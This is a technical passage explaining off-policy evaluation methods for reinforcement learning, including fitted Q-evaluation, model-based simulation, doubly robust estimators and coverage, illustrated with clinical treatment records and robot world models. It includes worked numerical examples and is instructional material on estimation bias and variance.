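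3. Draw a starting state, draw an action from $\pi_e$, draw the next state from $\hat P$, and continue to the end of the trajectory.
4. Repeat this many times and average the discounted total rewards.

Simulating more patients removes the noise of the simulation itself, but adds no information about real patients.

In robotics, the fitted model may be a video generator. In *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives an image and chooses a movement, the model generates the images that should follow, and the policy acts on those. This approach is attractive because testing on real robots takes a lot of labor. The paper cites an evaluation in which 2,500 real-robot trials took 100 hours of human work.

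### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does without a model of transitions. It estimates the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. This function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\;\middle|\;s,a\right],$$

which says that the value now is the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the patient ends up.

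FQE turns the equation into a series of regressions. It starts with $Q_0=0$. In round $k$, it computes a target for every logged step $i$,

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a'),$$

or just $y_i=r_i$ if the trajectory ended there. Then it chooses $Q_k$ from a class of functions $\mathcal F$, such as linear functions or neural networks, to minimise the squared error:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_i\bigl(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

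After $K$ rounds, the estimate is the average over the $n$ logged starting states,

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s_{j,1})\,Q_K(s_{j,1},a).$$

The logged action appears only in the prediction $f(s_i,a_i)$. For the next step, the method uses the target policy's action probabilities, regardless of what the clinicians did. The first round estimates the immediate reward, the second estimates the total reward over two steps, and so on. In the sepsis data, the only reward comes at the end of a stay, so each round moves the outcome back by one decision, and after 20 rounds it reaches the start of the longest stays.

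Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that a model built from a table of observed frequencies is a special case of FQE in which $\mathcal F$ contains every possible function of state and action. FQE is popular largely because any regression software can run it, and it has a fairly good record in benchmarks. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), for example, fits three FQE models from different random starting points for each policy and averages their predictions.

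### Low variance and hidden bias

Neither method needs a patient whose whole treatment matched the policy. They can combine one patient's response at hour four with another's at hour eight. In the earlier example of 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each and 50% agreement, they could use about 25,000 matching decisions.

Suppose one state described every patient and 98.3% survived each step under the recommended action, so that 80% would survive all 13 steps. A direct estimate of that 80% would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 130 points for ordinary importance sampling. Jiang and Xie express the difference through error bounds. For a problem like this one, the bound for importance sampling depends on the ratio between the policies' trajectory probabilities, which is $2^{13}=8{,}192$, while the bound for value-based estimation depends on the ratio between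 their state-action frequencies, which is 2.

This precision comes from treating those 25,000 decisions as interchangeable. If the state omits something that matters, or the regression has the wrong functional form, the estimate is wrong but its standard error is just as small. *Bootstrapping with Models* identifies two sources of bias in model-based estimates. The first is that the analyst has to make assumptions about any action that was never logged in a given state. The second is that the class of models may not include the true one, in which case the estimate converges to the wrong value even with unlimited data.

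Importance sampling has warning signs, such as a tiny effective sample size or weights that do not average 1, but direct methods have no equivalent. Squared error in the Bellman equation, measured on held-out steps, is an unreliable check on a fitted Q-function because it can be lower for a wrong function than for the correct one. Suppose that half of the patients in some state improve and half worsen, that all who improve survive, and that all who worsen die. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and there is no discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for the first state, 1 after improving and 0 after worsening. The correct function misses its target by 0.5 at the first step and by nothing at the second, for a total squared error of 0.25 per patient. A function with the values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 misses by 0.25 at each step, for a total of 0.125.

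Jiang and Xie explain that the squared error includes the variance of the target, and that this variance depends on the function being tested. Correcting for it directly requires two next states sampled independently from the same state and action. A simulator can provide both, but a patient's record contains only one. The variance can instead be estimated with another regression, which needs its own assumptions about the class of functions.

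### Errors that compound with the horizon

In a simulation, each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple bound for deterministic dynamics. If every one-step prediction is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and an error in one state changes the true next state by at most $L$ times as much, then the error after $k$ steps is at most

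$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

After 13 steps the bound is $4.7\epsilon$ if $L=0.8$, $13\epsilon$ if $L=1$, and about $48\epsilon$ if $L=1.2$. Patients whose condition tends to return to normal are therefore much easier to simulate than patients whose decline can accelerate. The bound also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. In policy evaluation, a wrong predicted state can lead the policy to choose a different dose, which increases the simulation's error further.

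A model-based estimate requires the model to be accurate in the states that the simulation visits, but the analyst fits the model to states that patients reached under clinicians' decisions. *Bootstrapping with Models* gives a bound on the resulting bias that multiplies the model's error at each step by the importance weight up to that step. A model can therefore have a small average error on the log and still produce a large bias for a policy that differs from the clinicians'. The bound is too loose to correct an estimate with, but it shows that the mismatch between policies, which importance weights measure, can also bias an estimate calculated without them.

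Jiang and Xie show that the error in FQE's estimated value equals the Q-function's average one-step Bellman error, over the states and actions that the target policy would visit, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and an unlimited horizon, a Q-function that exceeds its one-step Bellman target by one point at every step overstates the policy's value by 20 points.

Robotics researchers have recently been able to measure these errors because they can also run the policies. Ma and colleagues compared seven video models on episodes that chained 20 to 30 generated segments. The models that best predicted real outcomes were those that stayed faithful to the robot's actions over a long episode, not simply those with the most realistic frames. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The line fitted to the baseline models' results implies that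 a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, because the models generated successful endings for failed grasps. A policy that always succeeded would get about the right score. Further training to correct this problem cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both of its models made tasks look easier than they were, though it ran only five real trials for each task and policy.

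Shorter simulations reduce compounding model error, but the remaining rewards must then be estimated, usually with a fitted value function. With $\gamma=0.95$, that function's estimate still has a weight of 0.51 after 13 steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the simulation may also stop in states where the value function was not directly trained. Its method runs simulations until the model's estimated uncertainty crosses a threshold. This relies on the uncertainty estimate, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviews cases in which such estimates were unreliable enough to impair performance.

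### Bellman completeness

Jiang and Xie point to a classic result that FQE can fail even when the class $\mathcal F$ contains the true Q-function and the log is large. A small example with two states and one action shows how. Every patient moves to state 2 and stays there, and there are no rewards, so the true value is 0 in both states. The analyst uses functions of the form $Q(1)=\theta$ and $Q(2)=2\theta$, which include the truth at $\theta=0$.

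Since every patient's next state is state 2, the regression target is $2\gamma\theta$ in both states. No function in the class has equal non-zero values in the two states, so the regression has to compromise. If half of the logged steps start in each state, least squares gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\theta=1.14\,\theta\quad\text{for }\gamma=0.95.$$

Starting from $\theta=1$, the estimate passes 600 within 50 rounds, and more data would not help. Starting from exactly zero would avoid the problem here, but noisy rewards would introduce a small error that would then grow.

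The missing condition is Bellman completeness. Write $\mathcal T f$ for the expected regression target when $f$ is the current function. Completeness requires that

$$\mathcal T f\in\mathcal F\quad\text{for every }f\in\mathcal F,$$

so that the class can represent every updated function and not just the final answer. Giving each state its own value would satisfy it in this example. However, a larger class is not always better. The class that contains only the zero function is complete here, and enlarging it to all values of $\theta$ breaks completeness. An analyst therefore cannot simply switch to a bigger neural network and assume that the problem has become smaller.

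Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. Steier proposes a diagnostic for linear classes that checks whether held-out errors grow with the horizon, but it uses data from a policy that acts at random, which no intensive-care unit could supply.

Theorists have recently found ways to weaken the condition. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability to a mismatch between the logged steps and those the target policy would produce. In the example, half of the data come from state 1, where the target policy spends almost no time. Their method weights each regression by the state-action occupancy ratio. With their default settings, state 1 would receive 2.5% of the total weight, and each round would multiply $\theta$ by about 0.956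 instead of 1.14, so the error would shrink toward zero.

On a simulated pole-balancing task with 50 logs of 25,000 steps each, the weighted version reduced the average error from 6.000 to 5.148 and was better on 44 of the 50 logs. The gain is consistent but modest. The method still needs coverage and good estimates of the weights, and the proof does not extend to ordinary neural networks, which many applied studies use. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) instead proves that full trajectories can make up for the lack of completeness when value functions are linear in known features and coverage is good.

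### Over-optimism about rarely tried actions

Suppose that in one state clinicians chose action A for 100 patients, of whom 40 died, and action B for one patient, who survived.

| Action | Patients | Deaths | Survival in the fitted model | 95% interval for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |

A model built from these frequencies gives B a survival rate of 100%, so a policy optimised on the model will always choose B. If B is no better than A, this mistake happens whenever the single B patient survives, which is 60% of the time. If B's true survival rate is only 30%, it still happens 30% of the time.

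Over many logs, the estimate for B would average B's true rate, so it is unbiased on its own. The bias comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate. Optimisation selects B in the logs where its one patient survived, and B's estimate in those logs is always 100%. With five such actions, each tried once and each with a true survival rate of 60%, there is a 99% chance that at least one has an estimate of 100%. Light smoothing does not solve the problem. Adding one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death to each action gives estimates of 67% for B and 60% for A, so optimisation still selects B.

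The error also spreads to earlier decisions. Any action that tends to bring patients into this state appears to lead to certain survival, so an optimised policy may steer patients towards this state. Rawat describes the same effect in fitted Q-iteration, the version of the algorithm that searches for a good policy. Its regression target uses the highest estimated value among all actions, including actions that never occur in the data.

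FQE averages over the target policy's actions instead of taking a maximum, so it does not add this selection effect. It is therefore much safer than using the values a learning algorithm assigned to its own policy. Across about 450 training runs on stroke records, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that those values were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. But FQE cannot make up for missing data. On the 101 patients above, it too would value the always-B policy at 100%. Given new patients who all received A, its estimate for B would depend entirely on how the fitted function extrapolates.

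Some applied studies therefore restrict the search. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, for instance, steers its policy away from actions that clinicians were unlikely to choose. In the example, excluding actions with fewer than, say, 20 patients would leave only A.

### Why matching the clinicians' results is weak evidence

A common way to validate a model is to simulate the behaviour policy and compare the result with what happened. The loop diuretic study did this by comparing the estimated mortality under clinicians' practice with the actual mortality of held-out patients. A large discrepancy would reveal a problem, such as poorly defined states, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is sound.

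In the A and B example, clinicians chose A 100 times in 101. The model predicts that $(60+1)/101=60.4\%$ of patients survive under the clinicians' policy, which exactly matches the observed rate. If B actually killed everyone, the true figure would be 59.4%. A held-out sample of 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could not reliably detect the difference. Yet the model's prediction that everyone survives under an always-B policy would be wrong by 100 points. Comparing predicted and observed survival under the clinicians' policy weights each action by how often they used it, so the test is weakest for the actions on which a new policy differs most.

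More detailed comparisons have the same limitation. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* sorted patients into 20 groups by expected return and compared each group's expected return with its observed survival. The expected returns came from an algorithm that learns the value of the logged treatments, so a good match supports predictions about existing practice but provides little evidence about the new policy. Even a test on several policies can be too narrow. In one case in *WorldFailBench* (2026), a robot's real success rate collapsed when researchers moved a basket, but the video model continued to predict success.

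### Bootstrap intervals and what they leave out

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, show how to put a confidence interval on an FQE estimate. The analyst reruns every regression on each bootstrap sample of trajectories, which gives a distribution of differences between the new estimates and the original one. If $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are its 2.5% and 97.5% points, the 95% interval is

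$$\left[\hat V-q_{0.975},\;\hat V-q_{0.025}\right].$$

The resampling must use whole trajectories because steps from the same patient depend on each other. When Hao and colleagues resampled single steps in a small test problem, the resulting distribution was badly wrong.

They prove that the method works in large samples for linear functions, and *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) sets out a similar procedure for a broader class of functions. But the proof assumes completeness and coverage. If the function class is wrong, every refit tends to repeat the same bias, and the interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong value. For the always-B policy, about 63% of bootstrap samples would include the one B patient, and all of those would give 100% survival. The others would contain no information about B. Averaging several neural networks, as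 in the sepsis study with three FQE models, reduces training noise but does not address this problem either.

The interval also doesn't account for how the policy was chosen. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained 200 insulin-dosing models and kept the one whose FQE estimate had the highest lower confidence limit on the internal test set. Its estimated return there was 0.0 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.06), compared with −1.29 for clinicians. On patients from other hospitals, it was −0.63, compared with −1.02 for clinicians. The estimated advantage therefore fell from 1.29 to 0.39. Differences between the hospitals may explain part of the fall, but so may picking the best of 200 models on the internal test set, so the external result is more credible.

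The interval also does not reflect distortions introduced when the analyst prepared the data. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained insulin policies on records from a diabetes simulator, then ran them in the simulator to find their true performance. With the original decision times, FQE was reasonably accurate. When they grouped the records into two-hour or four-hour blocks, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that actually matched it or did worse. Bootstrapping the grouped records would not have corrected this, because every new sample would have contained the same distortion.

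## Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a direct estimate and uses importance weights to correct it. It converges to the policy's true value if either the fitted Q-function or the weights are right, and the analyst does not need to know which. With clinical records, both are usually somewhat wrong, so the estimator's behavior in that case matters a great deal.

### One decision

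Write $\hat Q(s,a)$ for the predicted reward and $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$ for the prediction under the target policy. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, adapt an estimator from survey statistics:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\hat\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right].$$

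The first term is the direct estimate. The second is the importance weight times the residual, which is the difference between the patient's actual outcome and the predicted one.

Suppose the target policy always takes action A, which has a true mean reward of 0.7 and which clinicians chose half the time. The reward model predicts a reward of 0.6 for A, and the behaviour model estimates that clinicians chose A with probability 0.8. With unlimited data, importance sampling gives $0.5\times0.7/0.8=0.4375$, and the doubly robust estimate is $0.6+\frac{0.5}{0.8}(0.7-0.6)=0.6625$. Correcting either model brings the doubly robust estimate to 0.7.

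| Predicted reward | Assumed probability | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4375 | 0.6625 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4375 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.85 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the product of the two errors, averaged over states:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}]-V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_s[\Delta\,\delta],\qquad \Delta=\hat Q-Q,\quad \delta=1-\frac{\pi_b}{\hat\pi_b},$$

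where both errors refer to the target policy's action. In the first row, $\Delta=-0.1$ and $\delta=1-0.5/0.8=0.375$, so the bias is −0.0375. The direct estimate is off by −0.1 and importance sampling by −0.2625.

The product is smaller than the reward model's error only if $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. Overstating the probability of an action always keeps $\delta$ in this range, but understating it by more than half puts $\delta$ below −1, and the correction overshoots. In the last row, $\delta=-1.5$, so the doubly robust estimate is further from the truth than the reward model alone. When the designers of an experiment set the probabilities themselves, $\delta$ is zero and the reward model cannot bias the result. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) favours the doubly robust estimator when the logging policy is fixed and known.

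A reward model reduces variance even when the weights are correct. If clinicians chose A only 10% of the time and the reward is survival, importance sampling has a variance of about 6.5 per patient, while the doubly robust estimator with the same reward model has a variance of about 2.2. A perfect reward model would only lower this to 2.1, because nobody can predict exactly which patients will survive, and the weights multiply the noise from this uncertainty.

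### Sequences of decisions

Jiang and Li extend the method to sequences by applying it at every step, starting from the end of the trajectory. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$, and $v_{H+1}=0$,

$$v_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

The estimate is the average of $v_1$ over all trajectories. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same quantity without recursion:

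$$v_1=\hat V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

Each bracket compares the prediction before a step with the reward plus the new prediction after it. Its weight covers only the decisions up to that step.

Suppose a patient's treatment involves two decisions, and clinicians follow the target policy half the time at each. The Q-function predicts an 80% chance of survival at the start, and 60% after the first recommended dose because the patient's condition has worsened. There is no discounting.

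| What happened | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| First dose differed from the policy | 0 | 0.8 |
| First dose matched, second differed | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both matched, patient survived | 4 | 2.0 |
| Both matched, patient died | 0 | −2.0 |

In the second row, importance sampling discards the patient, while the doubly robust estimator uses the poor response to the first dose to lower the prediction. In the last two rows, individual contributions still lie far outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and longer trajectories can produce much larger ones.

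Jiang and Li's variance formula shows that a good Q-function removes the variance that comes from the clinicians' choice of action, but not the variance from how patients respond. In the earlier example of 3,855 patients with 13 decisions and 70% agreement, ordinary importance sampling had a standard error of 15 percentage points. With a perfect Q-function, the doubly robust estimate would have a standard error of about 3.4 points if the risk of death were the same at every step, and about 6.5 points, no better than WIS, if the outcome depended entirely on the last step. Jiang and Li prove that, when the state has to be the whole history, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs with a perfect Q-function.

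On mountain car, with 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than importance sampling and weighted importance sampling (WIS) for all four target policies. In a sailing problem, WIS did equally well for two of the four. The doubly robust estimator was also used to decide which new policies to accept, with a policy accepted only if the lower confidence bound on its value was above the current policy's value. It accepted good policies that importance sampling was too noisy to approve. When the new policies were deliberately bad, it was about as safe as importance sampling with 5,000 trajectories. The behaviour policy in these tests chose actions uniformly at random, with known probabilities, so the results give little evidence about how the estimator performs on records where an analyst has to estimate those probabilities.

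### Weighted doubly robust and MAGIC

Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance further by normalising the weights, as WIS does. Their weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator replaces $w_{i,t}/n$ with $w_{i,t}/\sum_j w_{j,t}$ at each step. This introduces some bias in finite samples, but WDR remains consistent. In their simulations, WDR always had a lower mean squared error than the other estimators that use weights for the whole trajectory, including the ordinary doubly robust one.

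WDR did not always beat the fitted model alone. It was far better in a small problem called ModelFail, where the model converged to the wrong answer, but worse in ModelWin, where the model quickly became accurate. Even a perfect model has non-zero residuals when patients respond unpredictably, so the correction adds weighted noise to an estimate that was already right.

Their second estimator, MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining), blends the two. It computes a series of estimates that use importance weights for the first $j$ rewards and the model for the rest. At one extreme is the pure model, and at the other is WDR. MAGIC then chooses non-negative blending proportions $x$ that sum to 1 and minimise the estimated mean squared error,

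$$x^{\top}\bigl(\hat\Omega+\hat b\,\hat b^{\top}\bigr)x,$$

where $\hat\Omega$ holds the estimated variances and covariances of the estimates and $\hat b$ their estimated biases.

The biases are hard to estimate because the true value is unknown. MAGIC therefore estimates each bias as the distance by which the estimate falls outside a confidence interval around WDR. Suppose the model predicts 90% survival, while WDR gives 75% with an interval from 55% to 95%. The model's estimate is inside the interval, so its estimated bias is zero, and MAGIC gives it most of the weight because its variance is low. If more data narrowed the interval to 70% to 80%, the estimated bias would be 10 points and MAGIC would give more weight to WDR.

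This is a sensible way to minimise average error, and MAGIC was usually close to the better of the two methods or ahead of both. Its largest advantage came in a problem where the model was unreliable early in each trajectory and accurate later. But when few logged patients match the target policy, the interval around WDR is wide, so MAGIC stays close to the model and keeps any bias the model has. If a hospital is checking a surprising policy, agreement between MAGIC and the model may then add little independent evidence that the model's estimate is right.

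### The efficiency bound and double reinforcement learning

How accurate could any estimator be? The efficiency bound is the lowest mean squared error that a generally valid estimator can reach in large samples, given the assumptions the analyst makes. "Generally valid" rules out methods that succeed only by luck, such as always answering 80%. Without discounting, the bound that Kallus and Uehara derive is $1/n$ times

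$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(V(s_1)\bigr)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[c_t^2\,\operatorname{Var}\bigl(r_t+V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\bigr)\right].$$

The first term reflects differences among arriving patients. Each later term multiplies a measure of how unpredictable the next step is by the square of a weight $c_t$. If the state is the whole history, $c_t$ is the cumulative importance weight $w_t$. If the process is Markov, $c_t$ is only the ratio $\mu_t(s,a)$ of how often the two policies reach that state and action at step $t$.

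In the 70% example with equal risk at every step, the first version of the bound gives the same standard error as before, 3.4 points. The second gives about 0.8 points if patients survive at the same rate whichever dose they get. This reduction comes entirely from the Markov assumption. Knowing the behaviour policy's probabilities does not lower the bound, because the target policy's value does not depend on them. It does make the bound easier to reach.

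Kallus and Uehara's double reinforcement learning is designed to reach it. The analyst splits the trajectories into groups, fits the Q-function and the weights on all groups but one, and computes the doubly robust terms for the group left out. The analyst repeats this for each group and averages the terms over all trajectories. This procedure, known as cross-fitting, prevents a flexible model from memorising a patient's outcome, which would make that patient's residual misleadingly small. The Markov version uses $\mu_t$ in place of $w_t$.

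The estimator attains the bound if both inputs converge to the truth and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, for example when each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 trajectories, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so two fairly inaccurate inputs can still produce an accurate estimate. If only one input converges to the truth, the estimate can still be consistent but generally does not attain the bound. Rawat adds that the exact double robustness result treats the inputs as fixed. Cross-fitting makes them independent of the patients they are applied to, but even a correctly specified model has some error in a finite sample.

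For a single decision, *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) proves that if the analyst knows only the size of the errors in the two inputs, no estimator can guarantee convergence faster than the product of those errors. A faster guarantee requires an extra assumption, for instance about how smoothly outcomes vary with the patient's measurements.

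### When the inputs are wrong

Kallus and Uehara tested the estimators on a simulated Markov process with a horizon of about 30 and known behaviour probabilities. The table gives the root mean squared error with 4,500 trajectories.

| Estimator | Both models right | Wrong Q-function | Wrong model of $\mu_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Direct estimate | 0.43 | 10.8 | 0.43 |
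| Doubly robust with $w_t$ | 6.6 | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Doubly robust with $\mu_t$ | 0.43 | 5.5 | 0.44 |

When the Q-function is wrong, the doubly robust estimator with cumulative weights $w_t$ is still consistent and the direct estimate is not, yet the doubly robust estimator's error was three times as large. Consistency only guarantees that an estimate converges to the true value with unlimited data, and 4,500 trajectories were far too few for it to matter. The version with $\mu_t$ had a much smaller error, but it needs a good model of $\mu_t$ to correct a wrong Q-function, even when the behaviour probabilities are known. The version with $w_t$ is much noisier in practice, though safer in principle because it needs no such model.

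That experiment always had at least one correct input. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, examined what happens when both inputs are moderately wrong. They simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210 and hid about half of the outcomes, which is the same problem as evaluating one action when only some patients received it. The analyst saw distorted versions of the four variables that mattered. The resulting models looked fine. In one sample the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and the predictions of both models correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models.

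With both models wrong and 1,000 people per sample, the root mean squared error was 1.72 for regression alone, 12.10 for weighting alone and 157.21 for the standard doubly robust estimator. With 200 people per sample, the doubly robust error was only 12.96. It was probably higher with 1,000 because larger samples more often include someone with a tiny estimated probability and therefore an enormous weight. A few samples with extreme errors account for most of the 157.21, but the doubly robust estimator also had the largest median error of the three, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for regression. When either model was correct, its root mean squared error was below 2.

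The example favors regression because the outcomes were easy to predict, and Kang and Schafer found that other doubly robust constructions did better. Still, it shows that adding a second approximate model can make an estimate worse. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that with a wrong Q-function the doubly robust estimator can be worse than both importance sampling and WIS. They propose alternatives that are at least as efficient as all three in large samples.

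Another response is to limit the weights. *Estimators*, a documentation page for the Open Bandit Pipeline software, describes two such methods for single decisions. Switch-DR drops the correction for any patient whose weight exceeds a threshold. Optimistic shrinkage replaces each weight $w$ with

$$\frac{\lambda w}{w^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=100$, a weight of 1 becomes 0.99, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 100 also becomes 0.99. Both methods prevent severe failures like the one Kang and Schafer found, but they do so by relying on the reward model for patients whose treatment was rare. If the model is wrong for these patients, correct behaviour probabilities no longer remove the resulting bias.

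### Two models of the same incomplete state

The two inputs may both be wrong for the same reason, since the same analyst usually fits them to the same patients with the same summary of their condition. Model selection can also link them. The procedure in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) first selects an occupancy ratio from a list of candidates, then uses it to select the Q-function, so a poor choice of ratio could lead to a poor choice of Q-function.

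The invented vasopressor log shows the worst case. Suppose again that the severity column is missing. The analyst estimates that 90.5% of patients survive without the drug and that clinicians withheld it from 50%. Both figures describe the recorded data perfectly. The residuals of untreated patients average zero, so the doubly robust estimate is 90.5%, the same as the direct estimate and the importance-sampling estimate. The true value is 72.5%. The product formula accounts for the whole difference:

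| State | $\Delta$ | $\delta$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.905 − 0.50 = 0.405 | 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.324 |
| Stable | 0.905 − 0.95 = −0.045 | 1 − 0.9/0.5 = −0.8 | 0.036 |
| Average | | | 0.180 |

The missing variable makes both models wrong about the same patients. For severe patients, the outcome model overstates their chances without the drug, and the propensity model overstates how often they went without it. For stable patients, both models understate these quantities. The product of the two errors is therefore positive in both groups, so the products add up instead of cancelling.

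If the log had included severity and the analyst had left it out of only one model, the other model would have corrected the mistake. This is a good reason to give the two models different forms and to include every recorded variable that might matter in at least one of them. Neither step helps with a variable that nobody recorded. Kang and Schafer describe the absence of hidden causes as the foundation of doubly robust methods. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, also treat it as an assumption of the problem, which the method does not relax.

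Doubly robust estimation also requires coverage. If clinicians never took the target policy's action in some state, then $\pi_b=0$ and $\delta=1$, no matter what positive probability the behaviour model assigns to that action. The log contains no residuals for that action, so the doubly robust estimate keeps all of the Q-function's error in that state.

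## When the data do not cover the policy's actions

A log can lack actions the target policy would take or states it would reach. Some estimators still return a plausible number, with no sign that data are missing.

### Missing actions, rare actions and missing states

Suppose that in the invented vasopressor log, clinicians had given the drug to every severe patient. The log would then contain no evidence of how severe patients fare without it. The never-treat policy's true survival rate is still 72.5%, but importance sampling gives 47.5% because the severe patients add nothing to the sum, as if they would all die. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that for a single decision this bias equals minus the expected reward from the unsupported actions. Here that reward is 25 points, since half the patients are severe and half of those would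 survive untreated. Neither more data nor clipping the large weights would remove the bias.

The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst scores the outcome. If survival scores 0 and death −1, the missing patients still contribute zero, but zero is now the best possible result, and the estimated survival rate from the same log is 97.5%. This bias can lead an analyst searching for the best policy to choose a much worse one. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, with rewards between −1 and 0, a policy worth −0.7 can look as good as one worth −0.1 if the log lacks 60% of the first policy's actions, even with unlimited data.

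Weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates 95% survival, as if severe patients survived at the same rate as stable ones. A regression in which severity and the drug have separate, additive effects fits the three groups in the log perfectly. Stable patients did 10 points better without the drug, so the regression predicts the same improvement for severe patients. It therefore estimates their survival at 80%, when the true rate is 50%, and overall survival at 87.5%. The doubly robust estimate is also 87.5%, because the log has no untreated severe patients whose outcomes could be used to correct the regression. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, note that such extrapolation is justified if the model has the right form, but that the form cannot be verified from the log.

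Now suppose clinicians withheld the drug from one in every 1,000 severe patients. A log of 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of containing no severe patient who didn't get the drug, and most of the other logs contain exactly one. The regression stays fixed in the table.

| Untreated severe patients in the log | Importance sampling | WIS | Regression | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 95% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
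| One, who survived | 147.5% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 107.5% |
| One, who died | 47.5% | 31.7% | 87.5% | 7.5% |

Coverage technically holds here, and importance sampling is unbiased, but none of these estimates is close to 72.5%. The average weight, 0.5 in the first row and 1.5 in the other two, is a warning sign. When an action is truly absent, one minus the average weight estimates the share of the target policy's choices that the log does not support. Sachdeva and colleagues call this share the support divergence.

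A log can lack states that the target policy would reach, even when it covers every individual action well. Suppose the target policy withholds vasopressors from a patient in shock six times in a row, and clinicians withhold them 10% of the time at each decision. If those choices are independent, clinicians leave one such patient in a million untreated all six times. A log of 20,000 patients will almost certainly contain nobody in the state that follows. Checking how often clinicians took each action in each logged state would not reveal this. Every patient's importance weight falls to zero before that state, so importance sampling omits the outcomes after it. A fitted model still predicts them, perhaps as if the sixth untreated decision were like the first. The doubly robust estimator corrects the model's early predictions but relies on the model for later ones.

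### Coverage coefficients

A coverage coefficient summarises the mismatch in one number. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Then

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_{\pi_e}(s,a)}{d_{\pi_b}(s,a)}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the target policy ever uses a combination that the behaviour policy never produces. A stricter version, called concentrability, takes the largest ratio over all possible policies, which matters when an algorithm searches for the best policy.

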